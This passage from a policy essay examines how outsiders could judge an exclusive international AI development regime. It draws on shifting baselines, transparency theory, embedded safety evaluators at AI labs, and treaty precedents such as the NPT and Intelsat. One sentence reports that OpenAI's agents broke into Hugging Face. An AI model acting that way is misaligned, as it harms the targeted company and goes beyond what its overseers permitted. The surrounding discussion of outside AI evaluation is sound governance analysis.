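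One reply is that the regime should carry the burden of proof, and that the burden should be heavier the harder a closure is to reverse. The example supports this, since the regime has to show a risk above 0.4% to justify closing the laboratories for good, but only above 0.1% if it can reopen them for 20 units. If reopening costs less than about 17 units, closing them temporarily is better even without any risk, because it saves the 5 units needed to keep them going. So weak evidence might justify suspending a project for a few months, but dismantling its plants and dispersing its staff should require much stronger evidence.

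The founders may answer that a catastrophe is irreversible too, so rivals should have to prove that they are safe. But the calculation already includes the catastrophe as the loss of 1,000. The founders do have a good argument for acting quickly, and a suspension lets them do that. However, a suspension gets harder to reverse as engineers leave and skills fade, so the regime should need better evidence each time it extends one.

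All this assumes that people can find out whether the alternative is safe without opening it. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning. Biologists, for example, can study the plants in a valley without flooding it. Sometimes people can learn only by going ahead, as when an oil company has to drill to find out whether there is enough oil. The case for waiting is then weaker, and Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* shows that it can even disappear, using the release of genetically modified organisms as an example.

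AI safety may involve both kinds of learning. Researchers can study many safety methods on small models, but they may not know whether a rival's frontier model is safe until somebody trains it. A regime that forbids training the model until it is proven safe could therefore block it forever. In the example, if nobody can learn anything while the laboratories are closed, the right to reopen them for 20 units is worth nothing, and the risk needed to justify closing them returns from 0.1% to 0.4%.

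Fisher and Hanemann note that the practical answer depends on how much one has to do to learn. If a small, supervised training run would reveal most of what people need to know, the regime could allow that and little else. If the dangerous abilities appear only at full scale, a test that could reveal them would carry much of the risk the regime exists to prevent.

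## What evaluators can still know about the alternatives

If only a full-scale training run can show whether a rival's model is safe, and the regime forbids that run, an evaluator has to rely on what other people say about the model. Evaluators face a similar problem with every baseline. The people best able to describe the alternatives are those who have built frontier AI, and under an exclusive regime most of them will work for the regime or be out of practice.

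### Forgetting what used to exist

In 1995 the biologist Daniel Pauly argued that fisheries scientists tend to measure losses from the size of the fish stocks when their own careers began. The next generation starts with smaller stocks and treats those as normal, so nobody notices the full size of the decline. Pauly called this shifting baseline syndrome.

In *Rapidly shifting environmental baselines among fishers of the Gulf of California*, Sáenz-Arroyo, Roberts and colleagues (2005) compared three generations of Mexican fishers, 108 people in all, in waters where fish had become much scarcer over 60 years. Old fishers named five times as many depleted species and four times as many depleted fishing sites as young ones did. On their best day, the old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper as the young ones had on theirs. Few of the young fishers realised that large fish had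 ever been common.

These figures depend on memory, and fishers may come to remember their best catch as larger than it was. In 2009 Papworth and colleagues distinguished between generational amnesia, in which young people never learn what things used to be like, and personal amnesia, in which people forget changes they lived through. To identify either, a researcher needs independent evidence of what changed. In Imperial College London's *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge* (2009), one of the researchers says that time can warp individual and collective memories, and that nothing can replace long-term independent monitoring. *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* later found the syndrome in large online surveys about ten British bird species, but described the empirical evidence as still thin.

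Governments have an advantage over fishers because they keep records. Company and parliamentary papers still document Britain's armour industry a century after the Washington Treaty. An excluded state's archives might likewise contain the budget and staff list of a laboratory that closed in year 8, but not the models it would have trained by year 15.

Officials also have to think to look for past alternatives. By year 40, a minister who was ten at the founding will have spent a whole career in a country that rents its AI from abroad. An evaluator who doesn't know that an alternative existed will use the current baseline by default, comparing the regime with what is available today.

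### Ceasing to want what is out of reach

People can also stop wanting what they lost, even if they remember it exactly. The philosopher Jon Elster analysed this in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive if it adjusts to what is possible without the person intending it. He distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to want less and from changing one's mind after learning more.

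Suppose that 40% of people in an excluded state say they are satisfied with the regime in year 1 and 70% say so in year 15, although the state by then gets 50 units a year instead of the 60 it expected. Satisfaction may have risen because younger people have never heard of the country's old laboratories, or because older people remember them but no longer care. Or the population may have concluded, for good reasons, that a frontier industry wasn't worth the danger.

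A pollster could test for forgetting by giving a random half of the respondents a page about the old laboratories. If 50% of those readers were satisfied, compared with 70% of the other respondents, missing information would explain much of the contentment. If the page made no difference, people might have adapted or changed their minds for good reasons. Elster suggests that adaptive preferences tend to reverse when the option comes back, whereas preferences based on learning tend to last. An evaluator can't check for this reversal while the regime keeps the option closed. Emigrants who are free to work on frontier AI elsewhere offer some evidence, but they probably cared more about such work to begin with.

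Surveys can also make a regime look worse than it is, since people may remember a mediocre laboratory as a national triumph. If an evaluator dismissed every contented answer as adaptation, no survey could show them that a regime was serving people well. But even an accurate satisfaction survey measures only how people feel about the regime, not what an alternative would provide.

### Transparency as a substitute for knowledge

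Buchanan and Keohane call this difficulty the problem of factual knowledge. To apply their criteria, outsiders need to know a lot about how an institution works and what the feasible alternatives would probably do. The institution may withhold this information or make it too hard to obtain. Even public information may be too scattered or obscure to use.

They propose judging an institution by whether it provides the information needed to compare it with alternatives. Outsiders can usually tell whether it does, even when they can't tell whether an alternative would be more effective. If it persistently refuses, that alone creates a presumption that it is illegitimate. Similarly, a person buying a used car can reasonably suspect a fault if the seller won't let a mechanic examine it.

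Buchanan and Keohane distinguish narrow from broad transparency. Narrow transparency gives usable information to those who already hold the institution to account, which in MacAskill's design would mainly mean member governments. Broad transparency also gives it to people who think somebody else should be holding the institution to account. It requires officials to justify their most important policies publicly and to let critics respond in time. Narrow transparency isn't enough, because an institution can be accountable to the wrong people. Buchanan and Keohane write that the World Bank, for example, has traditionally been highly accountable, but to its biggest donors.

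Outside organisations whose interests are not too close to the institution's then have to check the information and put it together. Buchanan and Keohane think even scattered outsiders can restrain officials, who never know when somebody will combine harmless-looking facts into a damaging criticism.

The running example shows why the presumption matters. Suppose outsiders estimate that, if the regime had closed nothing, the inclusive regime would be worth between 50 and 70 units a year after transition costs. With a margin of 10, the exclusive regime would need to deliver between 40 and 60. It delivers 50, so outsiders can't tell whether it passes. If excluded states have to prove that it fails, the regime benefits from keeping outsiders uncertain. One could apply the presumption by requiring 60 until the regime releases better data. If the data showed that the inclusive regime would be worth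 65, the requirement would fall to 55, so the regime would have a reason to publish the data even though it would still fail.

The comparison with a used car has limits, partly because an excluded state often can't walk away as a buyer can. An AI regime also has good reasons to keep model weights and details of its security secret. Buchanan and Keohane allow for this by making the presumption of transparency strong but rebuttable. A regime that employs all the experts is a harder problem, because outsiders then have nobody who can interpret what it shows them. Even complete openness about the regime would not show how a laboratory that was never founded would have performed.

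### Outside evaluators in 2026

Evaluators of today's AI companies already face some of these problems. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to embed independent evaluators in the company, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly backed the idea. Altman promised "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

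Anthropic's first arrangements followed in October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes them. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out many of the terms. The table compares four of the arrangements.

| Evaluator | Access | What it may publish |
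|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Six people with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Its findings, with narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | Review of one chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models and records | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information |
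| Transluce, at OpenAI | Six weeks with selected models and OpenAI's own alignment tests | Results, except those on models used only inside OpenAI |

According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR's work at OpenAI covers a single large training run, which OpenAI acknowledged was narrower than METR had proposed. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

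Apollo Research may not publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls such rights "meta-transparency". They fit Buchanan and Keohane's approach well because readers can learn that a company withheld something, even if they can't learn what it was.

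Employees may still be afraid to talk. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reported that two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and that OpenAI disputed this.

The companies also supply much of what evaluators need. METR's *Featured Research* states that it takes no payment for its evaluations but that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens (units of model use). OpenAI is providing computing power for Apollo's and Transluce's tests. Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business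 with the companies they assess.

Anthropic's criteria require evaluators to hold no shares in the company and to have no financial or operational dependence on it, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. An evaluator that can test a model only with the developer's permission and computing power doesn't fully meet the requirement of operational independence. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. One difference is that Anthropic chooses its evaluators itself.

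Evaluators work with several competing companies, an advantage that an exclusive regime would remove. Outsiders can compare OpenAI's terms with Anthropic's and ask why OpenAI's are stricter. Altman made his promise after a rival had made one. If a single project did all frontier development, it would face no pressure from a competitor's openness, and an evaluator who lost access would have no other frontier developer to study.

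### Judging a claim that nothing else is feasible

These evaluators are studying existing companies and models, and even that is difficult. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is hard to ensure test results reveal much beyond the settings tested. An alternative that the regime has closed off can't be tested at all. If the regime says it would never have worked, an evaluator who has never built a frontier model has to decide whether to believe that.

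A review published in May 2026 suggests that outsiders can still find weaknesses in a developer's evidence. METR (2026) examined the section of an Anthropic risk report on AI systems automating AI research, and found that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk because of its sample size, the wording and coarseness of its questions, and earlier research showing that people calibrate such answers badly. A competent social scientist could have raised most of these objections without having trained a model.

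However, METR's reviewers had advantages that many evaluators would lack. They specialise in AI, and Anthropic had shared some of the non-public evidence with METR through other work, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. They also had to show only that an argument was weak, not how large the risk was.

Whether frontier experience is needed depends on the obstacle the regime cites. It might claim, for example, that a dozen excluded states couldn't open a safe laboratory within ten years.

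- If the reason is electricity or construction time, power engineers and builders can check it.
- If the reason is that the founders won't sell chips, the evaluator needs no technical knowledge to see that they could change their minds.
- If the reason is a shortage of skilled people, the evaluator can count them, but may not know how many the laboratory needs or how quickly others could learn.
- If the reason is that the laboratory's safety method would fail on a frontier model, the evaluator probably needs somebody who has worked on one.

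An evaluator can also compare what the regime says on different occasions. It has a reason to say that outsiders could soon build a dangerous model, which would help justify its bans, and that they could never run a good laboratory, which would help defend its record. Both claims could be true, because a reckless project may be much easier than a safe and useful one. But at least one estimate needs explaining if the regime's security staff expect outsiders to train a frontier model within two years, while its diplomats say outsiders lack the engineers to do so within ten.

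For the hardest questions, evaluators may have to ask former insiders, who know the most. But these insiders may hold a grudge or hope to be rehired, and their knowledge becomes outdated. Evaluators could get some experience by training smaller models, if the regime allows it, but they wouldn't encounter the problems that appear only at the frontier.

AI systems could help with the analysis, but relying on them would create another kind of dependence. Mother Jones reported that three researchers who investigated OpenAI after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July had only six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Better agents may solve that problem, but under an exclusive regime the best ones would come from the regime under investigation.

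An evaluator without frontier experience can often show that the regime's case is weak, but can seldom show that the alternative would have worked. If critics must prove an alternative feasible before it counts, the regime may pass simply because nobody outside it is qualified to prove it. Broad transparency reverses this burden of proof when the regime is hiding the evidence. It helps less when the regime has published everything it has but people outside it have lost the skills to understand it.

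## Treaty terms that keep the comparison fair

If by year 15 people outside the regime have lost the skills to judge it, publishing more data will not bring those skills back. The treaty would have to protect those skills from the start, and it could also require the founders to defend the regime again at fixed dates. But whatever helps an excluded state build a safe alternative may also help it build a dangerous one.

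### How the Non-Proliferation Treaty became permanent

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has been in force since 1970. Five of its members have nuclear weapons and must negotiate towards disarmament, and the others promise not to acquire any. Article X required a conference after 25 years, where a majority of the members would decide whether to continue the treaty indefinitely or extend it for "an additional fixed period or periods". They couldn't let the treaty lapse at that point, but they could have chosen one short final extension.

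Delegations from 175 countries took part in the conference in New York in April and May 1995. The United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995) lists three proposals. Canada proposed indefinite extension on behalf of 103 states, and eight more joined later. Indonesia, eventually joined by 13 others, proposed extension for successive 25-year periods. Mexico proposed indefinite extension with recommendations.

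Supporters of indefinite extension had prepared well. In early American and Canadian soundings, about 80 states were in favour and another 15 or 16 were leaning that way (PIR Center, 2025). By the third week Canada had signed up at least 90, more than half of the members, according to the Acronym Institute. South Africa had favoured 25-year periods, but it changed its position after it failed to win over enough non-aligned countries and came under pressure from the United States and its allies.

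A majority was legally enough, but most members wanted to avoid a divisive vote, so the doubters could ask for something in return for not forcing one. *The NPT in 1995* (Kimball and Rydell, 2020) describes the resulting package. One decision strengthened the five-yearly reviews. Another set out principles and objectives, including a nuclear test ban treaty by September 1996 and negotiations on material for weapons. A third extended the NPT indefinitely, and a separate resolution endorsed a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The conference adopted all of this without a vote.

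Several states objected immediately. Malaysia said a secret ballot would have had a different result and that the nuclear states now had "a carte blanche". It argued that extending the treaty in 25-year periods would in effect have made it indefinite while giving members a legal basis for reviewing the nuclear states' performance. Nigeria thought a permanent treaty removed the urgency from disarmament talks. Iran said the extension was conditional on the other decisions, whereas the nuclear states treated each decision as independent.

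The nuclear states' reading has prevailed in practice. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) reports that the review conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 all ended without agreement, each deadlocked over a single regional issue. The treaty stayed in force each time, though some experts think it has lost legitimacy (*UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations*, Geo News, 2026). If the treaty had been extended in 25-year periods, its members would have had to decide again in 2020, and the nuclear states would have needed their support again.

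It is unclear how much that leverage achieved. By Malaysia's own figures, the five nuclear states' arsenals grew from about 39,100 warheads in 1970 to 41,200 in 1995, so the approaching deadline hadn't produced disarmament. By January 2025, with no deadline in place, the world total had fallen to 12,241, probably in large part because the Cold War had ended. The case does show that members with the power to renew a treaty can extend it indefinitely and so give up that power. An AI treaty meant to be renewed regularly would have to rule out indefinite extension.

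### Intelsat's interim agreements

Renewal worked better for the weaker members of Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which MacAskill models his project. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States could have built a global satellite system alone, but it wanted influence in developing countries and a quick success in the space race. In 1964 it signed interim agreements with European states, Canada, Japan and Australia.

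The United States started with 60.1% of the votes, and a limit on new members' votes kept its share from falling below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5% from other members. For some of these decisions, the requirement dropped to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. COMSAT, a private company set up under an American law, managed the system.

European governments had considered threatening to build a rival, but they lacked the technology. They expected to catch up, so they accepted temporary American control in exchange for a promise to renegotiate. American negotiators also expected their lead to shrink and tried to make the interim period as long as possible. The agreements set some rules for the later talks, including a requirement that the permanent arrangements let every party contribute to policy.

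Intelsat's governing committee reported on the alternatives in December 1968. Negotiations began the following February and took more than two years. Japan and Australia proposed a compromise in 1970, and delegates agreed on a text in May 1971. The new terms took effect in February 1973. They capped the United States' vote at 40%, however much it used the system, and transferred management from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979.

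The interim agreements had disallowed regional systems, and the United States wanted to keep that rule. But Article XIV of the 1971 agreement let members set up separate, competing international systems. A member first had to consult the others to make sure that its system was technically compatible and to avoid "significant economic harm" to Intelsat. A purely domestic system only had to be technically compatible.

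The economic-harm rule protected Intelsat's income rather than safety, so using it to stop a safe competitor would have been entrenching closure. The rule was mild, however, because Intelsat's members could only issue recommendations in response. If an AI regime copied the rule and made the findings binding, it could close a careful laboratory merely for attracting customers.

The Soviet Union launched Intersputnik as a rival to Intelsat in 1971, but it stayed small. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. Domestic systems began to compete with it in the 1970s, regional ones such as Eutelsat and Arabsat in the 1980s, and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Competition forced Intelsat to cut its prices in rich countries. Its rules against price discrimination then required the same cuts in poor countries, where prices would otherwise have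 been much higher. Rich countries lost interest in supporting Intelsat, and in 2001 it became a private company.

Alternatives that stayed open eventually ended the regime, and its end may not have suited every country that relied on it. The members foresaw this problem and kept a small intergovernmental body to supervise the private company's service to countries that depended on it. An AI treaty that allows competition would need a similar provision for states whose hospitals and ministries run on the regime's models.

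### Expiry dates for an AI regime

The treaty in MacAskill's draft for Forethought is also interim, with a deadline of five years after AGI or 2045, whichever is sooner. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AGI had arrived, so whoever appointed its members could influence the deadline.

MacAskill doesn't specify what happens if the deadline passes without agreement. Intelsat's interim terms stayed in force until the new ones were ready. If the interim terms in his treaty did too, the founders would lose little by stalling. They might not need to stall, because amending the treaty is a major decision in his draft, and their own 67% of the votes would be enough to postpone the deadline.

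Excluded states may also have less to bargain with by then. Europe's position improved between 1964 and 1971, partly because nobody stopped it from developing satellites. In the running example, the best alternative would have given an excluded state 55 units a year at the founding but gives only 35 in year 15. A government that would have rejected an offer of 40 at the start might accept it at renewal. An expiry date alone could therefore reopen the bargain when the excluded state is weakest.

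In July 2026 Finke recommended a shorter, five-year cap on all members' training runs. During those five years, a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the cap. The conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties couldn't agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

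Finke warns that AI developers who are sure the agreement won't be renewed may spend its last years preparing for a rush. A company could build data centres in year 4 and start a huge training run on the day the cap ended. He also expects interested parties to focus their lobbying on the renewal decision. He would raise the cap in stages, which should make the rush smaller because the cap would not disappear all on one date.

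Because the parties may fail to agree, Finke suggests that a chosen group of members could be allowed to approve the move to the next phase. This might be sensible in a treaty that limits everybody equally, but in an exclusive regime the chosen group would probably be the founders, who would be renewing their own privileges.

A treaty could instead let the exclusivity expire while keeping the safety rules. After ten years, for example, any state could train a frontier model if it accepted the same inspections and tests as the project, unless a majority of the founders and a majority of the excluded states both voted to renew the ban. This is a suggestion, although Intelsat did something similar when it kept the global system but gave up the rule against regional ones. Excluded states could still demand money for their votes, but they couldn't threaten to let the safety rules lapse. The main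 risk is that the shared tests prove too weak for a world with many frontier developers.

### A right to leave and the means to use it

Many treaties let a member leave if it gives notice. The periods in the treaties themselves range from a few months to two years. (Finke's appendix gives six months for the NPT, but Article X requires three.)

| Treaty | Notice of withdrawal | Members that have given notice |
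|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 3 months | North Korea, in 1993 and 2003 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | 3 months | None |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | 6 months | United States, in 2001 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | 12 months | None |
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 2 years, with no exit before the end of 1936 | Japan, in 1934 |

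The states that used these clauses had something to gain from leaving their treaties. The United States could develop missile defences, Japan had shipyards, and North Korea had a reactor that produced plutonium.

Iran may be the next country to leave the NPT. Its lawmakers introduced a bill to do so during the war with the United States and Israel, according to Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*. On 23 November, the head of parliament's national security committee said that parliament could pass such a law urgently once the country's leaders decided to leave, according to Vesti.bg's *Иранският парламент е готов спешно да приеме закон за излизане от ДНЯО* (2026). Other governments have reason to take this seriously because Iran has enriched uranium to near weapons-grade levels, as AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement*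 (2026) notes. A country with no nuclear industry has the same legal right to leave, but its departure would change much less. President Trump has said that the war was meant to stop Iran from developing a nuclear weapon, so Iran's case also shows that nuclear capacity can attract an attack.

An example shows how much capacity matters for an AI regime. Suppose an excluded state gets 50 units a year if it stays. If it leaves, it gets 30 a year until it can open a laboratory with other states, and 75 a year after that. Its government looks twelve years ahead and, for simplicity, ignores building costs. Staying is worth 12 × 50 = 600 units. If the laboratory takes eight years, leaving is worth 8 × 30 + 4 × 75 = 540, so the state does better by staying. If the laboratory takes two years, leaving is worth 2 × 30 + 10 × 75 = 810. The treaty gives the state the same right in both cases, but the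 state can use it to demand better terms only in the second.

MacAskill's draft has no withdrawal clause. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, members can't withdraw from such a treaty unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the treaty's nature implies a right to it. Non-members aren't bound by the treaty, but they still face the loss of AI-related trade.

Finke wants a withdrawal clause mainly in case a state outside the agreement gets close to developing frontier AI, and would omit it if no such state existed. An exclusive regime shouldn't adopt this reasoning, because the more thoroughly it had removed its rivals, the less need it would see for a right to leave, even though excluded states would then have more reason to want one.

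A fairer clause would also cover what a departing state may keep, which might include the right to sell its equity at an independent valuation, bring its engineers home and go on buying chips for supervised projects. These terms are risky because a state planning a secret military project would want them too. The treaty could make them conditional on continued inspections, so that a state that left the regime would still be bound by the safety rules.

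### Reserve capacity and training places

The regime could let excluded states maintain a reserve, so that reopening a laboratory would take closer to two years than eight. These states would run a limited cluster under inspection, train models well below the frontier, and send engineers to work inside the project for a few years at a time. This too is a suggestion, and its precedents are only partial, since they did not involve the risk that a trainee would cause a catastrophe. Intelsat gave its members free access to its inventions and technical data, and the British Admiralty shared out armour orders in the 1920s to keep several manufacturers in business.

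The size of the cluster determines how quickly its owner could break the rules. MacAskill's threshold for frontier training is 10²⁷ FLOP. Suppose the reserve uses Nvidia's H100 chips, each performing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training.

| Chips in the reserve | FLOP in a month | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10²⁵ | 100 months |
| 100,000 | 10²⁶ | 10 months |
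| 500,000 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2 months |

If inspectors come every month and the regime needs four months to respond, it needs at least five months in total. A reserve of 100,000 chips passes this test, but one of 500,000 doesn't. Better algorithms, however, keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of ability. If the computing power needed halves every year, the 100,000 chips could produce an equally capable model in five months after the first year, and in two and a half months after the second. The limit on the reserve would have to tighten as algorithms improved, which would make the reserve less useful for practice.

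Somebody also has to decide when the excluded state may use the reserve freely. If the regime can veto that use, the reserve gives the state no leverage, and if the state can decide alone, the regime has little protection. An outside panel might decide instead, though both sides would then fight over who sits on it.

The nearest precedent for freezing a capacity instead of destroying it is the Agreed Framework of 1994. North Korea agreed to shut down its plutonium reactor and reprocessing plant under inspection, but kept both for the time being. The agreement collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. Within about two months, North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the NPT and restarted the reactor. It tested a weapon in 2006. The freeze stopped plutonium production there for eight years, but the preserved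 plant then gave North Korea a head start.

A frozen AI cluster might be less dangerous in one respect, because its chips would become outdated. An excluded state that kept upgrading the chips would be harder to stop. As in the option-value calculation, a reserve is worth having only if the chance of misuse stays small enough.

Training engineers from excluded states carries a different risk, because nobody can take back what they learn, as Urenco found with A. Q. Khan. They still couldn't train a frontier model without chips. The regime could offer them places in testing and safety research but not in model training. Excluded states would then at least have qualified evaluators, though these people couldn't run a laboratory by themselves. Some trainees might also stay abroad if the project paid better, so the treaty could require the regime to fund jobs for them in their own countries.

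### A dated record of the alternatives

Evaluators need to know what the regime's competitors were like before it closed them. The treaty could therefore require a record of the alternatives when the regime is founded and another whenever it closes a project. Each record would list the project's staff, chips, budget, safety evidence and plans, the reason for closing it, and the evidence that would justify reopening it.

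Intelsat's report of December 1968 is a limited precedent for requiring a regime to report on the alternatives. The interim agreements required the governing committee to set out the options for the permanent arrangements, and the negotiators started from a list that everybody could see. But the options were possible futures for Intelsat itself, and a regime is likely to be less fair when it describes a rival it wants to shut down.

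The excluded state should therefore file its own version on the same day, even though it has an interest in exaggerating its losses. Both sides could include forecasts that evaluators can check later. For example, if the regime predicts that nobody could open a laboratory like the closed one within ten years, and a member state opens a similar one in four, evaluators will know to distrust the regime's other forecasts.

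Recording the alternatives is much cheaper than maintaining a reserve, but it preserves less. A file can show how many people worked on a model without preserving their judgment. A description of the training methods detailed enough to help a successor could also help a thief. An independent archive could publish the budgets and forecasts immediately and keep the technical part sealed until the safety reason for the closure no longer applied.

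### Payments tied to what a state gave up

MacAskill reserves equity for countries in good standing, which gives them an income that rises if the project does well. But that income doesn't depend on what they gave up, so two countries with the same population would receive the same amount even if only one of them had shut down its AI industry.

A payment could instead follow the value of the lost industry. Suppose an industry earned 4 units a year when the regime closed it in year 8, and comparable companies inside the regime have tripled their earnings by year 15. The payment that year would be 4 × 3 = 12 units, whereas a fixed payment would still be 4. If the industry would have had only a 70% chance of surviving to year 15 without the closure, the payment falls to 8.4. That may still be too high, because some of those companies may have grown by taking over the lost industry's customers.

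The Agreed Framework is also a precedent for this. The United States promised North Korea two modern reactors to replace the ones it froze, and 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year to offset the lost energy. The oil shipments stopped in late 2002, when North Korea could still restart its old reactor. A state that had dismantled its industry would have had no comparable response.

Ecuador tried a similar idea without a treaty. In 2007 it offered to leave the oil under part of Yasuní National Park in the ground if other countries paid it about $3.6 billion, half of the income it expected to lose. It had received only about $13 million by 2013, when it abandoned the plan. An AI treaty would have to collect the money before the closure, perhaps in a fund that the founders can't withdraw from.

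Non-members need legal protection too, since the founders could otherwise amend the treaty to end payments to them. Under Articles 36 and 37 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty can give rights to a state that hasn't joined it, and the parties can't revoke those rights without that state's consent if they intended them to be irrevocable. The drafters would have to make that intention explicit.

Generous payments could also encourage a government to start a risky laboratory mainly so that the regime would pay to close it. Limiting payments to projects that existed before the treaty would prevent this, but it would leave out countries too poor to have a project by then. A government could also spend the payments on a secret programme, although the regime can monitor chip purchases more easily than money.

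### A burden of proof that grows with time

The treaty could also require better evidence each time the regime extends a closure. Nozick's argument for time limits on patents supports a similar requirement, and trade law already has a version of this rule.

The WTO's Agreement on Safeguards lets a government restrict imports that seriously injure a domestic industry. In an emergency, it can act for up to 200 days on a preliminary finding. A longer restriction requires a full investigation and can last four years. To extend it, the government must show that it is still necessary and that the industry is adjusting, and the total can't normally exceed eight years. The government must also relax a long restriction gradually.

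An AI treaty could apply similar steps to laboratory closures, though this is a suggestion. The regime might suspend a project for six months if it had credible grounds for concern. To continue the suspension for two years, it would have to convince an outside panel that the project was probably dangerous. After that, it would also have to show every two years that inspection or a smaller training run wouldn't be enough. If the regime failed to do so, the project could reopen under supervision.

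The panel's independence is very important because governments that review their own trade restrictions often find that they still need them. Duties on imports sold at unfairly low prices are supposed to end after five years unless a review finds that the harm would probably continue or return, yet some American duties have lasted for decades.

Rising standards of proof also carry a serious safety risk. Evidence about a laboratory may not improve with time, especially if the regime forbids the training runs that would provide it. A dangerous project could then reopen merely because nobody had been able to study it. To avoid this, the treaty could distinguish between a regime that hasn't investigated and one that has investigated without reaching an answer. The regime would have to fund independent research from the day it closed the project, and it would lose the case if it didn't. If the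 research was still inconclusive after a few years, the panel could allow a small supervised run or extend the closure for another fixed period, during which the regime would keep paying the excluded state.
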